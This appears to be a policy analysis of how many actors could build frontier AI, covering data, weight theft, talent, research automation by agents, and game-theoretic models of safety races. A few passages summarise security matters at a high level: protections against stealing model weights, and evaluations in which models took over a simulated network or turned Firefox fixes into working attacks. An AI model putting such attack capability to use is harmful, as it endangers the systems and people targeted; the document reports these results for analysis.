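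Methods also spread through gossip, researchers who change employers, and attempts to reconstruct them from public information, according to Epoch AI. But the laboratories that copied o1 within months had no record of what OpenAI had tried and abandoned, so they had to repeat some of those experiments.

Published research helps an actor build its own next system more than any other channel does, but the leading developers now publish little about their best models. They withhold details for commercial reasons, and a safety rule could give them another reason to do so.

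### Which data is scarce?

Text from the public web is the easiest data to get. The nonprofit Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of web pages, so a newcomer can start with much the same raw material as OpenAI. Choosing and cleaning the text is harder, and companies rarely explain how they do it. Demand for data has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per parameter in open models has risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

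Books, news archives and professional databases cost more because someone owns them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But copyright would be a weak barrier to an actor already willing to break a safety rule. A government could also order companies to hand over their archives.

Leading developers now compete for reinforcement learning data. This data consists of environments, each of which is a simulated workplace with a task and a grader that scores the model's attempts. For example, the task might be to repair a faulty program, and the grader might be a set of tests that the repaired program has to pass. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, says that the leading US companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and that followers, often Chinese, buy them later at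 a steep discount. He thinks this is one reason followers keep up, and that people overlook it because they focus on distillation.

A follower can also make its own training tasks. Z.ai used AI agents to create realistic developer workstations and programming problems for GLM-5.3, and automated part of the training. This approach works well in programming, mathematics and hacking, where a computer can easily check the result. It works less well in law, accounting or medicine, where grading well requires expert judgement and the documents are private. Lambert expects open models to struggle to keep up in these fields. The leading companies have another advantage there because they have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models.

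Superintelligence would need to be good at all of these. But if automated AI research came first, an actor might need only the data for AI research, which falls somewhere between programming and law in how easily answers can be checked. A computer can check whether a new training method works, but each check may take a large experiment. A follower could invent plenty of research problems for its AI but lack the chips to grade the answers.

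### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, with none of the losses of distillation. The thief can remove its safeguards, train it further, and generate as many answers as they like to train other models. The developer can't stop this by banning an account. A thief who doesn't also take the training software and data would find it much harder to build the next model, unless the stolen one could do AI research itself.

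A model's weights are a large file, which makes them slower to steal. Copying weights the size of GLM-5.3's, about 6 trillion bits, takes 100 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, copying them takes a week, which gives the developer more time to notice. Anthropic adopted limits like this, among other protections, in May 2025.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve certain kinds of access. The controls are designed to stop attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies, but not states that target the company specifically with sophisticated methods. Those states are the attackers most likely to have the chips for a large project. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research institute RAND, identifies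 38 distinct methods of attack and sets out five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. By Anthropic's own description, its 2025 standard falls well short of the top level.

Insiders are a particular problem because research staff need access to do their jobs, so they can leak material without a sophisticated break-in. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and a copy was on the public internet within about a week.

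AI is also making break-ins cheaper. AISI built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, in a run that would cost about $46 at Z.ai's prices. The network had no active defenders, so this is poor evidence about attacks on a well-guarded laboratory. Epoch AI reported a more worrying result in October 2026, when it found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, and those with access to stronger closed models have a few months' head start.

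### Attempts to limit the spread

Developers have tried restricting access to their models. Anthropic already barred use of Claude from China when the alleged distillation took place, but the accounts involved got around the ban through commercial proxy services. Giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations was more effective. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and the restriction gave them about five months before an open model had comparable skills.

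The US government has done little about open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models covers certain closed models but reportedly no open ones so far. A company could therefore release an open model, which it can't control afterwards, without the review that a closed model could face.

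China may have more influence here, since its companies develop the strongest open models. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover running restricted models abroad but would still let foreigners use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and listed preventing misuse among its aims. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

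Because of the exemption, the draft would not affect models like GLM-5.3 that are already public. But it would still require simplified licensing, which could let the Chinese government stop a future open release that it considered too dangerous or too valuable. The immediate effect on the open frontier would be modest. On December 3, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so losing access to Kimi would have set downloaders back by about three months.

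## How scarce skilled researchers are

An actor with chips, data and a downloaded model still needs people who can build something better with them. Among the leading companies, Anthropic had about 5,300 staff on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and OpenAI had about 4,500 in 2026. Many of them do work unrelated to training models. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's openings and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Openings are a rough guide to current staff, but they suggest that total headcount greatly overstates the number of researchers.

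Older headcounts better indicate how many people a frontier project needs. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4, and Anthropic began that year with 85, according to The Information. DeepSeek's main papers up to R1 had a little over 200 authors. A few hundred people were therefore enough to lead in 2023 and to come close to the frontier in early 2025. Projects have since become more complicated, but much of the extra work, such as building practice tasks for reinforcement learning, requires more common skills than designing a large training run.

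Nobody publishes a count of the people who can do this work, so these figures are guesses. If a third to a half of the staff at OpenAI and Anthropic build models, the two companies have about 3,300 to 4,900 such people. The other three large American developers might double that, and Chinese laboratories might add one or two thousand, for a total of roughly 7,500 to 12,000. By headcount alone, that would staff 25 to 40 projects of 300 people each. Fewer people decide how to design and run the largest training runs. If about ten developers each have 100 to 300 of them, there are 1,000 to 3,000 in the world.

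Staff data is unlikely to settle this soon, because the available counts are inconsistent. Epoch AI's *AI companies* warns that its staff counts are not directly comparable, because Google DeepMind's figure excludes support staff elsewhere in Google while OpenAI's includes its own support staff. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* notes that market research firms often report more employees than the press does, without explaining why.

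Staff are expensive, but chips cost far more. Kabir (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic spent that amount on employees, or $107,000 per worker per month. At that rate, a team of 300 would cost about $385 million a year, 3 to 6% of the $6 billion to $14 billion of compute needed for a year of research around a 10²⁷ FLOP run. The best-known researchers cost much more than average. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

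### What papers leave out

Much of what these researchers know is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that they have never written down and might struggle to explain. A paper describes the method that worked, but it rarely lists the alternatives that failed, or explains which odd readings during a training run mean trouble or whether a gain in a small experiment is likely to hold at a hundred times the scale.

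OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes many steps at which research can fail. Researchers have to think of an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and combine it with everything else in the main run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process, so a newcomer with excellent ideas but a weak infrastructure team may make no progress.

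Tacit knowledge moves mainly when people change jobs. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher in San Francisco can go straight from one laboratory to another. Trade-secret law forbids researchers from taking files, but they still remember which approaches failed. Elsewhere, employers may use garden leave, paying departing employees to stay away from competitors for some months. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects that garden leave and the leading laboratories' efforts to retain staff will slow senior hiring at new companies.

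It is less clear how quickly newcomers learn the job. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Since Anthropic has stayed at the frontier, either recruits pick up most of the know-how within months or a small group of long-serving staff holds the part that matters. In the second case, the departure of a few dozen of those staff could matter more than a thousand hires. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made many employees rich. It is too early to tell whether they will now leave, a question Palazzolo raised in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

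### China's supply

China trains more AI researchers than any other country. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth or so, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. But 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, up from 11% three years earlier. Among the top 2%, 57% worked in the United States. These figures are four years old and cover published research, which is a poor proxy for the ability to run a large training project.

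DeepSeek's workforce suggests that China no longer depends on researchers trained abroad. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution at Stanford University traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of them had returned to China. Some senior researchers have returned too. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent.

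China and the United States have both made it harder for researchers to move between them. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and other reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In September 2025, the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. China's measures keep know-how in the country, while the American fee may lead some Chinese graduates to return home and work for Chinese companies. China's chips could support one national project or two or three company projects, and neither country's restrictions would leave China short of people for them.

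### Companies founded by leavers

If talent were enough, researchers who left the leading laboratories should have been able to build frontier models elsewhere. Several tried between 2024 and 2026, at start-ups with more money than almost any before them. The last column below shows how many H100s each start-up could have rented for a year, at $2 an hour per chip, if it had spent all its money on them.

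| Company | Founders | Main funding reported by early 2026 | H100s for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two others | $3 billion | 171,000 |
| Reflection AI (2024) | Two former Google DeepMind researchers | $2 billion | 114,000 |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, and colleagues | $2 billion | 114,000 |
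| AMI Labs (2025) | Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and colleagues | $1 billion | 57,000 |

Safe Superintelligence could have paid for a fifth to half of the year of research around a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, and the others could have paid for less. Some arranged to get more computing power. Google agreed to supply Safe Superintelligence with its TPU chips, and in March 2026 Thinking Machines announced a deal with Nvidia for at least 1 GW of new systems, starting in 2027.

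As of December 2026, none of the four makes one of the strongest public models. Reflection set out to build open-weight models at the frontier, but the best American open-weight model is Amazon's. Thinking Machines' first product helped customers adapt models that other developers had trained. Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, so its lack of a public model is weak evidence about its progress.

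These companies are an imperfect test because they are young and AMI Labs is pursuing a different kind of AI. They may also have less of the relevant talent than their reputations suggest. FutureSearch notes that Thinking Machines has far fewer people who verifiably held senior posts at leading laboratories than one would expect from its total staff.

Anthropic and Cohere are older companies and make a better comparison. In late 2023, Anthropic had 300 employees and Cohere, a Canadian developer founded by former Google researchers, had 275. But Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion, about 16 times Cohere's $435 million. Anthropic is now at the frontier and Cohere is not, although Cohere also chose to concentrate on cheaper models for businesses. Musk's xAI began in 2023 with a dozen founders and had the largest known training run two years later. It hired experienced people, as the others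 did, but it also had a vast data centre.

Chips without an equally strong research team have not been enough either. Microsoft and Amazon have plenty of chips, but their own models trail the leading ones. This may be partly because they rent out so many of those chips.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

AI may soon do much of this work. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, complete the research work that staff give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

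These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't show that agents can do 46% of a researcher's job. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, so part of the rise may come from better choices about what to delegate. The time bands are estimates of how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

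They also don't measure whether research as a whole is going faster. In August, OpenAI's agents already worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning accounts for a tiny share of what the agents produce. Interviewed researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate important ideas for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

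Evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. The company estimated that by August Claude was leading 26% of its AI development work, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction, under supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance was probably the main cause. However, METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

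Faster staff do not speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments still take time and chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that work done five times faster would be enough, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times. If progress depends on labour through a simple power law, then:

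speed-up in progress = (speed-up in labour)^a, where a = ln(2) ÷ ln(labour speed-up that doubles progress)

This makes *a* about 0.19 using Anthropic's estimate, 0.33 using the AI Futures Project's and 0.43 using Redwood's. Even using Redwood's estimate, if staff worked twice as fast, progress would speed up by only about a third.

### More actors, or fewer

Automated research could let actors with chips but few researchers build frontier superintelligence. Obvious examples are G42 in Abu Dhabi and the cloud companies building large sites without a team that can train frontier models. Agents can also replace some tacit knowledge. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped, because agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting. A newcomer's agents would lack information about OpenAI's internal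 software, but they could learn the newcomer's own.

A newcomer can currently afford such help. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices. For 300 researchers working 250 days, that comes to $180 million a year, less than half of what their salaries and benefits would cost at Anthropic's average. OpenAI also asked 101 people how many colleagues they would trade for frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that staff already see agents as a substitute for many people.

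Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Six more doublings would take the median researcher's spending to over $150,000 a day. At that rate, 300 researchers would use $11.5 billion of agents a year, as much as the rest of the project's computing would cost. Growth like that can't continue for long, and prices may fall, but a project that uses agents to make up for a shortage of researchers can end up short of chips instead. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

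A leader can also keep its best agents to itself. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an idea of how much this would slow a follower. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Those with Fable 5 matched in 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If all research work gained as much, the follower's disadvantage in overall progress would be 12 to 29% under the three values of *a* above. This was a pilot on a single task with an unusually clear goal, so the true figure could be well outside that range.

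A disadvantage of that size would not exclude anyone, but it could grow if each generation of agents speeds up development of the next and the leader stops releasing them. IFP warns of a widening gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to the public. Leaders have a strong commercial reason to use AI to improve AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals if it does not do so.

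Automation will probably first increase the number of actors able to build frontier systems, then reduce the number who can compete for the lead. While actors can buy good AI agents or download them for free, the agents make up for missing staff. Once agents do nearly all the research, the leader's private models and larger number of chips will matter more, though a follower could still reach a given level of ability later. IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested full automation by 2028. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI progress, so the second stage had probably not begun.

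### The tightest limit for a newcomer

Compute is the tightest limit for most newcomers. A company can hire a few hundred capable people within a year if it pays enough, but a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and the chips for a year of research cost at least 15 times as much as the team. Companies founded by some of the field's best-known researchers still had too few chips to compete. Models are easier to get than either people or compute, since a newcomer can download one that is only months behind the frontier.

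A shortage of skilled people is the tightest limit on actors that already have the chips, such as Amazon, Microsoft and perhaps the United Arab Emirates. A small group with experience of the largest training runs might help them more than another data centre. A safety rule could ease this shortage. If the United States stopped its leading developers from training larger models, thousands of skilled people would have less to do, and an actor outside the rule could hire some of them. The chips would stay where they were unless their owners could sell or rent them abroad.

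## What race models say about adding competitors

An extra competitor is one more possible builder, and it may also make the others hurry. Researchers have studied this effect with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice. Nobody has fitted these models to the behaviour of real AI developers, so they are more useful for explaining why competitors race than for predicting how fast.

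### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model that several later papers extend or criticise. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

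score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The enmity e runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

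s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

A team's own carelessness matters when it wins the race. A team with nine rivals wins a tenth of the time, so it has much less to lose by being careless than a team with one rival, which wins half the time.

The formulas are different when teams know their own capability or everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, where the range of capability is twice the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

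| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row, and halving the enmity reduces the danger wherever it is above zero. More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. A leader with a close rival therefore takes few precautions, and the second team is usually closer when there are more teams.

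More teams make the race more dangerous, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

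*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) argues that the finding about knowledge depends on two strong assumptions, one of which is that the slightest lead decides the race. In the paper's own model, which has two competitors, a small lead only improves the chance of winning. Public knowledge then often makes the race safer, because competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less.

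The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because losers tend to be weak competitors that cut corners and because each side relies on the other's precautions. A model in which the loser can also cause a disaster is closer to the case of superintelligence, where a follower that finishes a year late could still build something dangerous.

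Enmity is easier to change than ability. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge by which the winner gives a share τ of its profits to good causes. Firms then compete for a smaller prize, which has the same effect as multiplying their enmity by:

(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × d)

Here d measures how bad the firms consider the donation, on the same scale as e. If the winner gives away half its profits and d is 0.2, the factor is 0.56. With five fully informed teams, μ = 2 and an enmity of 1 before the pledge, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 49%. Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge take effect only once every competitor has signed, so each newcomer would have to sign too. They also recognise that a winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise.

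### Gan's model of the final stretch

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff period." This period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which is close to superintelligence.

Each lab has its own chips, and its compute doubles every six months. It spends a share x of this compute on making AI more capable and 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. It chooses x once, for the whole period. With Gan's inputs, the takeoff period lasts T months, where:

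2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 ÷ x)

A research share of 50% gives 18 months. Cutting the share to 25% adds only about four months, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

The danger in any month rises with the AI's capability and rate of improvement, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay lets a lab reach each stage with more safety knowledge, but it also adds months of exposure to the remaining danger. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the usual mathematical constant. The "value of a month", V, is the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers H, so a V of 1% means that H falls by 0.01.

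A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three labs |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Discount rate, the value a reward loses when it comes a month later | 0.25% a month |
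| κ | Contest sensitivity: a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ | 0.075 a month |
| π | The prize's share of the industry's total value, Π ÷ (Π + NB) | 0.5, since Π = 3B |

With this κ, a lab that finishes seven months after its only rival still has a 37% chance of winning the prize. Chinese developers lag by seven months on average, and a lab that far behind would have good reason to race.

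Suppose one lab is deciding whether to accept a month's delay. Gan assumes that each lab produces 1/N of the industry's danger, so the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by V ÷ N. This protects all N labs, but the lab that slows down counts only the benefit to itself. It also gives up r by getting its reward later, and κ(N − 1)π ÷ N through worse odds of winning the prize. It accepts the delay if V ÷ N is at least as large as these two losses together. Multiplying everything by N gives the condition:

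V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. A rule that set the same research share for every lab would leave their odds of winning unchanged and cut the whole industry's danger at once. The labs would therefore gain from a month's delay whenever V was at least r.

In the main scenario, V rises with the research share, so racing labs speed up until V reaches their hurdle. The next table gives the hurdle for two, three and four labs, with Π fixed at three times B.

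| | π | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle, per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 0.60 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 0.50 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 0.43 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | | | | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

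Four labs already put everything except the 5% for safety into research. They would go faster if they could, so adding a fifth lab doesn't change their speed. Adding the second lab causes the largest proportional increase in the hurdle, raising it twentyfold from the 0.25% that a lab would have with no rivals or under a common rule.

A rule that cut the field from four labs to two would nearly double the length of the takeoff period, but the probability of catastrophe would still be 53%. The common rule does far better, but only because it almost stops capability research. If that rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

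### What the figures depend on

Gan took the three labs, the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and chose κ so that three labs would spend exactly half. The row for three labs therefore repeats the inputs. The other rows follow from those inputs and from further assumptions, such as the size of the prize, so none of these figures is an estimate of what will happen.

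In a less dangerous scenario, the effects go in the same direction but are smaller. If three labs racing at full speed face a 25% chance of catastrophe, their hurdle is 1.7% a month and a common rule lowers the chance to 3.8%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes three labs choose a 50% research share. The same is true if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, as some forecasters expect.

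On average, the prize accounts for most of the extra danger from racing in the main scenario. Without it, three labs would put only 0.33% of their compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%. If each lab competed for the prize but counted all the danger it added, it would put in 3.1%, and the probability would be 33%. The prize and the labs' failure to count all the danger they add make each other worse, so the prize's share of the extra danger depends on which one Gan removes first. The share is 91% if Gan removes the prize first and 39% if second, for an average of 65%. In the 25% scenario, the average is 44%.

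### One restrained lab, shared findings and separate dangers

In Gan's model, a rule that binds only one of the three labs reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule that binds all three. If one lab must keep to the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its two rivals cut their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It falls to 6% if the rule binds all three. A milder limit of 10% lowers the probability to 68% if it applies to one lab and to 52% if it applies to all three.

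Rivals may not slow down when one lab does. If N labs start at the same speed and one slows slightly, the others follow only if Π ÷ B, the size of the prize relative to the rest of the business, is greater than N(N − 2). That threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. A single rival will therefore always slow down a little, while a larger group may speed up if the ratio is below the threshold.

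In Gan's model, requiring more safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, but labs offset part of the gain by going faster. When every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, racing labs increase their research share from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. A commitment to safety audits with no limit on speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, would not slow the race in this model.

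The race disappears if every lab immediately publishes each discovery about capabilities, because the labs then advance together and speed no longer affects who wins the prize. Each lab's research also moves the whole industry forward, so the labs share the extra danger and the benefit of arriving sooner in the same proportion. The hurdle therefore falls to r, as it does under a common rule.

In practice, AI developers are far from sharing everything. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and the leading developers publish little about their methods. Delaying publication gives the publisher a head start, which restores some of the competition. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, which could use the published findings too. Sharing everything might slow the labs in the model while giving many more actors the means to build superintelligence.

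The effect of adding labs also depends on where the danger comes from. In the main version, a fourth lab makes each of the others less dangerous, because all four split a fixed total. That is a strange assumption if every project could lose control of its own AI. Gan therefore tries another version in which each lab adds its own danger, equal to a third of the original total at any given research share. The condition becomes:

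V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

The hurdle is now 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Each lab races hardest when there are three, since the prize matters less as more businesses of value B join the industry. But the total probability of a catastrophe still rises with every lab added, at least up to five, because more labs could cause one. Adding labs therefore makes the world less safe in both versions, but whether it makes each lab faster depends on the assumption about danger.

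### Racing at a loss

In Gan's model, each lab brings its own chips, so a larger field has more compute in total. In practice, a new project may take chips from an existing one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry that splits a fixed pool of resources among its firms. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed, AGI comes sooner, and the risk of disaster once it arrives is higher.

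Once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so a firm that left the race would give up its chance of winning and still be at risk. As Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation but keep building. They may prefer a rule that binds everyone over dropping out alone.

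The critical number also matters for limits on chips. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety. Above the critical number, more resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on each firm's compute would therefore slow a small group of developers but might lead them to put less into safety. The critical number for real companies is unknown.

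Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about a single firm's restraint. In their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing, because a firm that can secretly reverse it has a reason to do so.

### Developers that copy each other

In the models so far, competitors calculate their best move. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers instead imitate whoever is doing well. Safe developers pay for precautions and work at speed 1. Unsafe ones pay nothing and work at a speed s greater than 1, but have a probability p of a disaster that wipes out their gains. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it.

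When the prize is close and much larger than any earnings along the way, the outcome depends on the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones (s) and the chance that an unsafe developer loses the prize to a disaster (p). Safety is better for the group when p is above 1 − 1/s, because the risk then outweighs the gain in speed. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster, so unsafe development spreads by imitation unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

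If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these two values of p are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers adopt unsafe methods even though all of them would do better with safe ones, so Han and colleagues think regulation is needed in this range. With more competitors in each race, the range widens and the zone in which developers choose safety on their own disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless developer that beats all the others.

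Below 33%, they conclude that regulation would do harm by slowing useful innovation. This is a poor guide to superintelligence, because it counts only what competitors gain and lose. Most people would not accept a 30% chance of a worldwide disaster for faster progress. The conclusion makes more sense for ordinary AI products, whose failures mainly hurt the companies that sell them.

The results can also change when developers do not all compete with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same game on networks. On a grid where every developer has the same number of competitors, almost nothing changed. On very uneven networks, where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe development became much rarer. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a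 well-connected minority. This might work for the thousands of firms that build on AI models, but it is less promising for the frontier developers, because nearly all of them compete directly with each other.

### When racing is not the equilibrium

Competitors can have good reasons to stop if they can see and respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Going further raises profits but may trigger a disaster that ends them. A firm whose rival has stopped should stop too once the added danger outweighs the added profit. For example, if another step would raise its profits by 3%, the firm would continue if the chance of disaster were 2% but stop if it were 4%.

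This gives both firms a reason to stop by that point. The first to stop knows that its rival will see it stop and do the same, because the rival will have nobody left to race. The same reasoning works for any number of firms, since each one that stops can expect the remaining firms to follow until the last has no reason to continue. So adding competitors does not necessarily lead to endless racing if all the firms immediately see each other's decisions and know that the others are rational.

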